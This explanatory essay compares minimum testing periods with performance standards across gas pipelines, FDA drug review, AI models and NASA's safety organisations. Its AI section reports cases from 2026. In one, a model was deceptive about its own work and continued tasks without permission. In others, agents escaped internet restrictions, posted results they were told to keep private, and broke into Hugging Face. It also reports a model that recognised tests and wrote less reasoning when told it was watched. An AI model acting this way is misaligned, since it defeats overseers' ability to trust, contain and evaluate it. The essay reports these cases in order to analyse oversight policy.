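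When the federal government introduced its pipeline rules in 1970, it exempted lines already in use. A company could keep running an old line that it judged satisfactory at the highest pressure the line had reached in the five years before July 1970. A line that had reached 400 psi could stay at 400 without anyone showing that it would survive 500. Years of safe operation showed that the pipe could carry its usual load, but not that it had any margin above that, and they could not rule out a crack that was still growing.

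California had already exempted pipe from before 1961, as Hall told a state senate committee in testimony about San Bruno. The section that exploded there in 2010, laid in 1956, escaped testing under both the state and federal exemptions. It had a weld flaw that was visible when PG&E installed it. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011), by the board that investigates American transport accidents, lists the exemptions as contributing causes of the disaster and says that a pressure test "likely would have detected the installation defects". It also found that federal officials had added their exemption at the last stage of writing the rules, without letting the public comment.

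The board saw no safety justification for the exemption. It recommended a pressure test with a spike for every gas transmission line built before 1970, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman.

### What has replaced the exemption

The rules that followed in 2019 are narrower than the board wanted. The exemption is still in the regulations, but companies can no longer rely on it for many lines in populated places. They must establish a new safe pressure for an exempt steel transmission line if it runs at 30 per cent or more of its rated strength and passes through a densely built area or another place where a rupture would do great harm. The requirement also covers some places where the harm would be more moderate, if inspection devices can travel through the pipe. Companies must do the same for lines that lack complete records of an earlier test and are in the more dangerous locations.

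Pipeline operators have until 3 July 2028 to deal with half the mileage and generally until 2 July 2035 to finish, and can ask for one more year. They may therefore not reach the last pipes until 25 years after the San Bruno explosion and 65 years after the original exemption.

A company can also meet the requirement without a pressure test. It can replace the pipe, analyse its remaining strength in detail, or use another technology after notifying the regulator. It can also cut the pressure, normally to no more than 80 per cent of the highest level that the line sustained in the five years before October 2019. This restores much the same margin as a test at 125 per cent of operating pressure, but the line then carries less gas. However, a past pressure reading doesn't show that the pipe could still survive that pressure today, whereas a new test would.

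In April, the federal pipeline regulator, PHMSA (2026), proposed to change a rule that, according to an industry association, some operators and regulators read as requiring tests of metal samples cut from the pipe during each pressure test. PHMSA said it had never intended such a requirement. The change would not affect the eight-hour test.

### When the regulator has the deadline

A minimum testing period makes the company wait, while target dates for reviewing drug applications put time pressure on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The dates are part of a system in which companies pay fees towards the agency's work. They limit how long its staff spend reading the evidence but do not shorten the trials that produce it.

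In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times, and found that the first group had more safety problems after reaching the market. Reviewers who were running out of time may have approved drugs whose risks they would otherwise have questioned further. But difficult applications also take longer to review, so they may reach the deadline more often and lead to more safety problems even if reviewers never rush. Comparing a drug approved just before its deadline with a similar one approved just after helps to separate the two explanations, though such drugs may still differ in ways the data do not record.

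The FDA challenged the data, and the three researchers defended their conclusion in a reply. Serious problems such as withdrawals are rare, so moving a few drugs from one group to the other can change the result substantially. The study supports concern about hurried reviews more than any particular estimate of the harm, and it does not show that the FDA should have no deadlines. Patients who need a new drug are worse off when a finished application waits for review.

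A regulator could keep its target date and protect the time that reviewers need. Suppose a review normally takes 200 days and the deadline is day 300. If the company sends a large new set of data on day 290, a fixed deadline leaves ten days to read it. Guaranteeing reviewers at least 60 days after any major addition would move the decision to day 350 and give the company a reason to send its data early. Without that rule, a company under pressure could meet every minimum trial length and still leave the FDA little time to review the results.

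### What a minimum period cannot measure

A minimum testing period helps most when an effect takes time to develop and nobody can speed it up. However much money was spent, the FDA could not have known in September 2020 how volunteers injected in late August would fare in the second month after their injection.

But a minimum testing period doesn't ensure that the testing is thorough. A vaccine company could wait two months and ask its volunteers few questions, and a manufacturer could fly an aircraft for 150 hours in calm weather from the same dry airfield. The FAA says that reliability flights should cover an aircraft's normal operating environment, but it is harder to audit whether conditions were normal than whether the aircraft flew 150 hours. The pipeline rule leaves less room for weak testing, because it fixes the pressure as well as the eight hours.

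Waiting longer also does little to find rare effects. Suppose a vaccine causes a serious reaction in one person in 100,000, always within six weeks. In a trial with 20,000 vaccinated people, the chance of seeing at least one case is about 18 per cent. Extending the follow-up from two months to four does not change that chance, which rises only if more people are vaccinated.

In 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed minimum test mileages that developers of driverless cars would have to complete before moving to the next stage of permission. Like flying hours for aircraft, test miles expose a vehicle to situations its designers did not plan for. A car that crashed once every 16,700 miles on average would have only a 5 per cent chance of covering 50,000 miles without a crash, so a crash-free test of that length is good evidence that a car crashes less often than that. But there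 is roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven in the United States, so the same test gives almost no evidence about whether the car would kill more people than a human driver does. Developers can also collect easy miles on quiet roads, and a regulator has to decide whether the count starts again after a major software change.

A performance test is better when engineers know which failure they fear and can provoke it. A tester can push a dummy pedestrian in front of a car a hundred times in a day, in darkness and rain, while the same car might drive for months before a real pedestrian stepped out. Likewise, a few hours at 125 per cent pressure reveal weaknesses in a gas pipe that could go unnoticed for decades at its usual load, as San Bruno showed. But developers can prepare for performance tests. A car that reliably stops for the dummy may still fail to stop for a child on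 a scooter, especially if the regulator publishes every scenario in advance.

The choice between a minimum testing period and a standard to pass therefore depends on whether testers can produce the harm on demand. If they can, the regulator should usually set a standard and not make a company wait after passing it. If the harm takes time to appear, a minimum period is hard to replace, and if it is rare, the regulator also has to keep looking for it after release. Krause and Gruber wanted the vaccine trials to continue after authorisation, with the placebo groups kept for as long as feasible, because vaccinating those volunteers would remove the comparison. They therefore argued that an emergency authorisation should not by itself require companies to vaccinate the placebo group immediately.

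## Testing time and waiting periods for AI models

No American law requires an AI developer to test a new model for a minimum period, as the FDA in effect required of vaccine companies in 2020. Developers choose how long to test, and have sometimes tested only briefly.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers six months to test GPT-4, released in 2023, but only days to test o3, its newest model. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved said testing had become less thorough and had too few resources, and that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should be getting more cautious, not less.

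Developers seem to have cut back most on the slowest tests. To find out whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, testers fine-tune it (train it further on specialist material) and measure how much it improves. That takes custom data and outside experts. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but the Financial Times reported that it had run them only on older, weaker models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini said GPT-4o could solve one biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for any newer model.

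Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, partly by automating its tests. The reported figures are in calendar time, so they can't show how much of the lost time automation made up. Automation probably helps least with fine-tuning tests, because people still have to find experts and assemble the data.

A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training. The public then gets a later version that nobody has tested in the same way. OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. That may be true, but outsiders cannot confirm it, so any rule about testing time has to specify which version the time applies to.

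### Outside testers and the 30-day review

Developers decide how much time outside testers get. The longest visits of 2026 were inspections of a company's work rather than tests of one model before release. METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic starting 12 August, according to the newsletter Tech Trenches. Under a November agreement, Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

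Outside testers may get no time with a model before its release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that usually tests models before they launch, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic did not let the institute test Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September, though American testers had access. Three weeks later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico's sources said the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Neither company confirmed this to ITPro.

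The American tests come from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes the procedure.

1. Federal agencies create a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building passes the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials.
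3. If the model passes, the developer may give federal evaluators access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners".

The agencies must create the tests, but they can examine a model only if its developer agrees. The order does not require companies to wait 30 days or get approval, and the government cannot stop a release if its evaluators find something alarming or run out of time. Unlike the two months of follow-up for vaccines, the 30 days is a maximum, so a company that offered four days would still be participating properly.

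The threshold also concerns hacking, so a model that is dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology might never meet it. Like any check tied to release, the review does not cover internal deployment before release.

The agencies finished the detailed framework by the beginning of August, and the White House kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* says that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose who took part. Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". Tech Times points out that a voluntary review can still influence companies that sell to federal agencies and banks. But when participation is secret, a company's reputation with anyone else hardly depends on whether it takes part.

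### Delays that developers chose in 2026

OpenAI slowed itself down several times in 2026. According to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), it paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. In September it paused training of its most capable models because an AI agent had got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot.

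About a week later, OpenAI cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train the same underlying model further, and Altman described the decision as normal business, since users would not have liked the product.

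That cancellation is good evidence that a test result can stop a release. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model that customers wanted, because in this case safety and sales both favored cancelling. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must now pass a safety review before employees use it for practical work, and another before the public does. OpenAI names no minimum time for these reviews, so the people under pressure to release a model have a reason to press for a quicker review.

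Anthropic announced two delays on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing down. One postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei gave better security and alignment as the reasons, said that no incident had prompted the decision, and promised to wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

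The company used some of the time to reassign staff. It had recently moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that staff found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems.

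Anthropic will also wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Security and safety research may go ahead during that time if Anthropic has judged the model safe to use internally. Amodei called the waiting period an experiment and said the company might lengthen it.

Testing time and waiting periods are meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. The best evidence that this has begun comes from METR's visit to Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that around 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from the company's own use of AI. However, METR found the evidence from staff very hard to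 interpret, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

### Proposals for a binding wait

In the same essay, Amodei asked for a law imposing a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During that period, a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" could not be used to help improve future frontier models. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei named no bill, sponsor or committee for the idea on the day he published the essay.

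Earlier in the month, Anna Wang had described a more detailed scheme in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026). Under her proposal, a developer may use a checkpoint internally only for safety testing until a set number of days after filing the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so the developer can't file one version and then use another under the same entry. The auditor doesn't need to see the weights.

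| | Anthropic's trial | Amodei's proposed law | Wang's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 |
| What the new model may not do | Capability research | Improve future frontier models | Anything except safety testing |
| Who sets the length | Anthropic | Law, with an agency able to extend it | A legislature |

**When the waiting period starts.** Anthropic counts from the end of training, but that point isn't always clear because developers often keep adjusting a model after the main run. Under Wang's scheme, the developer files checkpoints throughout training and keeps training during each checkpoint's waiting period. Suppose it files one every Monday and the wait is ten days. The first checkpoint becomes usable on the Thursday of the following week and the next a week later, so from then on staff always have a version between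 10 and 17 days old. The scheme also settles the argument over o3, because testers would already have had the exact version that employees go on to use.

Wang considered having the waiting period also pause training of the next checkpoint, but decided against it because a pause would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Better methods would also accumulate during the pause, and the company could then apply them all at once. Her scheme instead blocks almost all internal use of a new model during the wait, including uses that Amodei's would allow, such as writing code for the company's website.

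Wang's proposed waiting period would cover a whole family of models as soon as any checkpoint in it was substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait. A company therefore could not avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. If "substantially" meant ten points on some agreed scale and the last model to finish its wait scored 100, a checkpoint scoring 112 would bring its family under the rule, even if it followed checkpoints scoring 104 and 108. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty, and models below a fixed level of capability would never be covered. The scheme depends on somebody measuring capability soon after each checkpoint appears, and the developer will usually have the first results.

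In an emergency, Wang would let the auditor release one named checkpoint early, for one incident only. Her example is a model that is already doing damage, when the developer has just trained a patched model that could counter it. The body that sets the rules would have to confirm or revoke the permission within a fixed time. These limits matter because every developer with a deadline will be tempted to call the deadline an emergency. Amodei's proposal instead gives discretion to lengthen the wait.

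In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes a simpler alternative to a fixed number of days, which is to let companies use only publicly released models for their own research. Anyone can see whether a model is on sale, so no auditor would have to count days. But the rule would give a company eager to use a new model in its research a reason to release it sooner, which could put the public at risk.

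### How much time a wait would buy

Researchers keep working with the previous model during a 60-day wait, so the wait doesn't simply delay everything by 60 days. Suppose each new model takes eight units of research. Researchers using today's tools do one unit a month, and each new model doubles their speed once they are allowed to use it. The table shows when each model is finished, with and without a two-month wait.

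| Model | No wait | Two-month wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | month 8 | month 8 | none |
| Second | month 12 | month 13 | 1 month |
| Third | month 14 | month 16 | 2 months |
| Fourth | month 15 | month 18 | 3 months |

The wait has almost no effect while models take a long time to build, but its effect grows as research speeds up. In this example, a two-month rule delays the fourth model by three months. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the reaction from running away. The comparison is only partly right, because the wait slows the loop but sets no lower limit on the gaps between models. The gaps shrink from four months to two and then to one without the rule, and from five to three and then to two with it. Under the rule, a fifth model would follow the fourth after only one month.

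The AI Futures Project has a much more elaborate model of how AI could speed up its own development. Eli Lifland, who works there, ran the proposed waits through it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

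| Wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges, and he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The two sets of results agree, but this is weak confirmation because a mistake in their shared model would affect both.

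He thinks the postponed training run matters much less than the 14-day wait would if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. The model estimates the effect of the postponement at two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued, and the company can apply what it learns to the run when it starts. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both claims can be true, since a company can give up a commercially valuable lead without much affecting when dangerous AI arrives. The security repairs may also be worth more than the two or three days.

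In September Amodei had written that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. A delay of 126 days is only about a third of a year. In Gould and Bostock's results, each extra day of waiting between 14 and 60 days adds about 1.9 days of delay. If that rate held, a company would have to wait about six months with each model to gain a year. This estimate extrapolates well beyond two results, but a six-month wait is closer to the nine-month lag that the AI Futures Project had already suggested than to anything Amodei has asked for.

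### Checking a wait from outside

Tech Trenches makes the sharpest criticism of Anthropic's two delays, which is that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The critic accepts that the schedule moved. Anthropic told investors in its 26 October registration statement that it had recently delayed training a new base model "for more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But Anthropic alone still decides how long the delay lasts and when the security work is good enough to end it.

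A waiting period is easier to check than a postponement because it starts from an actual event. A postponement is measured from a planned date, and a company can always claim it had planned to start sooner. However, the date that starts Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, when the model is finished, and the record of who used the model both stay inside the company. The critic notes that Amodei's essay doesn't say who checks the 14 days or who logs the jobs that use the new model. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

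Filing a hash would establish the date but would not reveal a copy that the developer never filed, so the auditor would also need to know which models the company was running. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a system in which a company would log every job on its chips, with the model and data used and the person or AI agent that started it. The company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify it. Dean and Larsen designed the system to measure how compute is divided, but suggest that it could also verify waiting periods. An auditor could search the log for research jobs that a model started during its wait.

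Dean and Larsen argue that, with further safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to deceive them. That may be accurate enough for checking a compute share, but at a developer with 100,000 chips, 6 per cent is 6,000 chips, and a new model might do a great deal of useful research on far fewer. To check a waiting period, auditors therefore need to be able to find particular jobs, which is harder than getting the totals roughly right.

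### Exempt work

Anthropic decides for itself which research is about safety and which is about capability. Dean and Larsen would count any job that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also helps with safety. They would have companies classify jobs using AI and human reviewers, and publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that were not counted as capability work. A company that had misclassified capability work would risk having to describe it publicly.

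Wang's version needs a much simpler distinction, because the new model may only undergo safety testing. An auditor who found it writing training code or answering staff questions would know that the company had broken the rule. But safety researchers could not use the best model for up to 90 days, even to find weaknesses in the company's own systems. Anthropic's exemption lets them use it but is harder to enforce. Which is better probably depends on how much more the newest model helps safety researchers than the one they already have. If it is only slightly better, as Gould and Bostock's explanation for the small delay implies, researchers would lose little under Wang's rule.

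Even the narrow exemption leaves a serious hazard. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were being tested for hacking ability. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes another unreleased OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, got onto the internet and posted them. The agent that contacted a chatbot in September was in training. Wang's scheme allows both testing and further training during the wait, so it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack or the chatbot query. OpenAI has responded by cutting its training systems off from the live internet and monitoring them. Developers would need such containment however long they waited.

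### Waiting without testing

Amodei's proposal would slow self-improvement even if a company kept a model idle for 60 days and learned nothing about it. The wait's value to safety depends on his other proposals, which include mandatory risk assessments, tests by the government or licensed outsiders, and government power to block a model.

Mowshowitz supports these ideas but doubts that they are strong enough. He points out that the big developers already test their models, and that a company could write a risk report that met the requirements but revealed little. Lifland expects disputes over whether a model is safe enough to release, because the science of risk assessment is poor. He would still give the government the power to block models, because he trusts companies' judgement less than the government's.

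Extra days also can't solve every problem with the tests. According to Rodriguez, researchers testing Astra found that it could tell it was being tested about half the time, so its good behaviour proved little. When they told it that somebody was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. The researchers told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. A longer wait might have given them time to design better tests, but only a rule for what happens when testers are unsure would have changed the outcome.

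Wang would let the waiting period grow because she expects more capable models to show more faults that short tests miss, such as those that arise over long tasks, through a model's memory or when many copies work together. The argument for vaccine follow-up is similar, but most vaccine reactions are known to begin within six weeks. Nobody yet has comparable evidence for AI models, so the choice of 10, 14 or 90 days is largely a guess.

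### Rivals who do not wait

Every week that a company delays a model gives its competitors a chance to win its customers, investors and researchers. Rodriguez argues that this is why no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them think a slowdown would be safer. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protection. Voluntary waiting periods are also most likely to fail when a competitor does this.

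A law covering every American frontier developer would remove this pressure between them, which is the main argument for Amodei's version over Anthropic's. It would not cover Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that they would not simply catch up, because much of their progress depends on following American companies. They train on the outputs of American models and buy datasets more cheaply a few months later. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, and one estimate based on computing power suggests that they would trail by about 13 if they could not learn from American models. If American companies held back releases for six months, their Chinese rivals would also lose six months of new models to learn from.

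This reply works best for delays to public release. A ban on using new models for research would slow American progress itself. ChinaTalk's article treats that as a separate case, which would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Gould and Bostock's 126 days would take a little over four months off a seven-month lead if Chinese progress did not slow at all. That comparison is crude, but it suggests that a 60-day wait is tolerable and a six-month wait might not be.

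Lifland and Amodei disagree about what to do with that limit. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and seems to believe that careful American companies can make the risk very small. Lifland thinks making it that small would take many years of slowdown, far more than any lead over China would allow. He welcomes the 14 days as practice and the 60 to 90 days as a first step, but wants a longer wait. He would prefer that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

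## Safety functions independent of cost and schedule: NASA, the US Navy, nuclear plants and Boeing

A budget, a reserve of chips or a testing period gives little protection if the manager it limits also judges whether he has kept to it. Hazardous industries often leave that judgement to a safety unit whose staff are not responsible for costs or deadlines. Having such a unit does not guarantee safety. NASA had one when it lost the space shuttle Columbia, and so did the American nuclear plant that has come closest to a serious accident since the 1970s.

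### Five parts of independence

An organisation can make a safety inspector independent in some respects but not others. Suppose the chemical plant's fifth inspector reports to head office, so the plant manager can't order her to drop a finding. If the plant still pays for her time, he can buy less of it. If head office pays her but he writes her appraisal, annoying him could hurt her chances of promotion. Even if he controls neither her funding nor her appraisal, she may only have the power to advise, and the vessel will keep running while head office considers her advice. If she does have the power to stop the vessel, she still needs to see the maintenance log to judge when to use it.

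A safety unit's independence therefore depends on its reporting line, source of money, control over its own staff, power to stop work, and access to information. An organisation chart shows only the reporting line, which is also the easiest of these to change after an accident, because separate funding means taking money from someone else.

Woods (2012), in *How to design a safety organization*, proposes four tests. Woods, who studies safety at Ohio State University, had advised the Columbia investigators. Congressional staff then asked him how to design a safety office that would meet his standards, and he admits that the question caught him off guard. He answered that it should be:

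- independent, so that it can challenge senior managers' assumptions about risk;
- involved in everyday decisions, such as granting waivers and reviewing whether a launch is ready;
- informed about how people actually do the work and how that is changing;
- informative, meaning that it uses what it knows to direct changes where the organisation is weakest.

Woods points out that these requirements conflict, and the clash between independence and involvement is the hardest to avoid. An inspector who attends the plant's morning meeting for five years knows which pump rattles, but she has also taken part in the decisions not to fix it, so criticising them means criticising herself. An inspector who visits twice a year has no such ties but sees mostly paperwork. Woods warns that managers who feel threatened by a safety office can keep it away from real decisions and busy with irrelevant statistics.

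Woods calls a second trap "cold water and an empty gun". The safety office raises doubts that stop production (the cold water), but has nothing to offer when managers ask for help that fits their budget and deadline (the empty gun). Managers listen for a while after an accident, then begin to work around the office as the memory fades. Woods would therefore give the safety office substantial money of its own to help the managers it checks, for example by training crews to respond to unexpected faults. He would also choose its leaders from outside the normal chain of command.

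Woods reasons from case studies and does not compare organisations that passed his tests with ones that failed them. He also recognises that he is asking leaders to fund a group that will question their decisions. Those leaders can later withdraw the funding.

### NASA's safety offices before Columbia

NASA changed its safety reporting lines several times without changing who funded the work. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA briefly had an Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance in the early 1960s, funded by the human spaceflight programme. By 1963 the office had disappeared from the organisation charts. The board does not explain why, but the programme could have closed the office by withdrawing its funding.

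After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress made NASA set up separate safety offices at its headquarters and its spaceflight centres. It also created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts that still reviews NASA's work. The safety offices' funding remained tied to the programmes they oversaw.

The commission that investigated the Challenger accident of 1986 asked for a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office within months but did not give its head that authority. In 1990 GAO found that safety offices at the field centres still got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to check. It recommended central funding, which NASA had not introduced by 2003.

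The Shuttle programme could therefore decide how much safety work to "buy" from a centre's safety office. The board objected that programmes "sustain the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them". At the Johnson Space Center, one official held four posts across the centre, the programme and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities before each launch.

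Safety staff also lost access to information. A 1996 contract moved much of the Shuttle work to a single company. NASA shifted from "oversight", where its own people inspected the work, to "insight", where they relied more on reviews and measurements. It cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and NASA came to depend on the contractor to find and report problems.

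The programme also controlled waivers. Its list of critical parts covered 5,396 hazards, and NASA classed 4,222 of these as ones where a failure would destroy the Shuttle and kill the crew. The programme had granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222, about three-quarters. It had left more than 36 per cent of those waivers unreviewed for ten years.

On 1 February 2003 Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing shortly after launch and made a hole that let in superheated air. During the flight, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the Shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. Safety staff attended the meetings where managers and engineers discussed the foam, but said very little.

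Their silence doesn't prove that money was the cause. The board also blamed overconfidence after many safe landings, and an independently funded safety officer might have believed the same reassuring analysis. But the board found that these officers also could not do their own detailed analysis, so the programme almost always had more information in a dispute.

### What the Columbia board asked for

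The board wanted to take technical decisions away from the Shuttle programme. It recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would write the technical standards, decide what counted as an abnormal event and verify that each launch was ready. Only the authority could grant waivers from the standards. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost".

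The board separately recommended that the headquarters safety office have its own resources and line authority over everyone working on Shuttle safety. The House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003) reproduces the board's explanation that it was describing the qualities of a safer organisation without prescribing a detailed structure, which left the design to NASA.

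NASA accepted every recommendation within days, but the House Committee on Science's *NASA's Response to the Columbia Report* (2003) notes that NASA's first plan contained little about the technical authority. The committee's staff added that NASA had a poor record of carrying out recommendations that were not about hardware. They also questioned its plan to have the Shuttle programme review all the waivers by January 2004, since the programme had granted them.

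Sean O'Keefe, NASA's administrator, was reluctant to let anybody outside the agency approve the next launch because he thought it would blur the message that NASA's own managers were responsible for safety. Independent checks do have this drawback, since a manager who knows that somebody else must sign may examine the evidence less carefully. However, after Challenger an outside team from the National Academy of Sciences had the power to reject NASA's technical changes, and it turned down the first two designs for repairing the failed rocket joint. A group that could only advise would have had to persuade NASA to reject them.

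### What NASA built

In July 2003, before the board had published its report, NASA created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center at its Langley site in Virginia. The centre brings in specialists to study difficult technical problems for the programmes. NASA first said the centre was consistent with the board's thinking, then withdrew the claim when the board publicly disagreed.

NASA funds its Engineering and Safety Center through the chief engineer's office at headquarters, so a programme manager cannot shrink it by refusing to buy its services. Engineers can also bring it a concern without their programme's money or approval. But it does not own the technical standards.

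| | Shuttle safety staff in 2003 | Authority the board wanted | Engineering and Safety Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | Shuttle programme | Headquarters | Headquarters |
| Control of waivers | None, the programme decided | Sole control | None |
| Power over a launch | Advice, plus a signature by the headquarters safety office | Independent check of readiness | Advice |

NASA set up the technical authority before the next Shuttle flight, in July 2005. It gave the role to its chief engineer, who issued warrants to senior engineers. Each warrant holder had the final word on technical standards and waivers for a particular system or engineering discipline, and did not answer to the programme.

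Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, replaced the warrants the following year with the arrangement that NASA still uses. Engineering, safety and medical staff at the centres act as technical authorities for the projects they work on, and report through a separate line from the project managers. The two lines meet at the administrator, who settles any dispute that nobody resolves lower down.

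In Woods's terms, Griffin's change gave up some independence for more involvement. An engineer who works on a spacecraft every day learns things that a distant warrant holder would have to ask about. But NASA's rules for spaceflight projects allow a project manager to proceed "at risk" while a disagreement goes up the two lines, if he informs the level above. A technical authority can therefore take a dispute to the administrator without being able to stop the work in the meantime.

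The old problem of people with two jobs had returned by 2017, when GAO reported that officials acting as technical authorities for NASA's new Moon rocket and capsule also had programme responsibilities. This put them in the position of checking work they helped to manage. GAO recommended separating the jobs, and NASA agreed only in part.

### The Starliner flight

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. Five thrusters failed as it approached, and it could no longer move forward. The crew docked after recovering four of the thrusters. NASA had planned a flight of 8 to 14 days, but after months of tests and argument it brought the capsule back empty in September. The astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

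NASA commissioned an independent investigation and released its report in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes the organisational findings, which came from 66 interviews. Thrusters had also failed on both earlier uncrewed flights. Before the first of those, in 2019, tests had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them for. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heating problem.

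The schedule put constant pressure on the work. In the five years before the crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date, because managers repeatedly postponed the launch in small steps. The delays added time, but a team that always expects to launch soon will find it hard to start a year-long redesign.

During the flight, technical teams complained that they had too little time to analyse the data. Some people felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. The engineers who asked for pictures of Columbia's wing had been in a similar position. Interviewees thought that optimistic managers in the programme and at Boeing were lobbying for the capsule, and one compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill".

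NASA admitted that wanting two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions. Investigators named this as one of three root causes of the Starliner mishap. Another was NASA's hands-off management of Boeing, which left the agency without enough knowledge of the capsule to certify it with confidence, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. The third was weak systems engineering at Boeing.

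The result is mixed evidence about the structure. The people who doubted the capsule won the most important argument, over whether the astronauts should return in it, and they were probably right. An organisation that ignored its dissenters would have put the astronauts on board. Another thruster failed during the empty return, leaving no backup for one direction of control, and the investigators said that losing the remaining thruster would have killed a crew.

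But the launch needed the same caution. NASA's rules require technical authorities to agree before a programme accepts a risk to a crew's safety, so they presumably agreed to fly with the heating problem unsolved. They still had their posts and their pay. They may have agreed because they depended on what Boeing told them, as the Shuttle's safety staff had depended on its contractor, since hands-off management also limits what technical authorities know.

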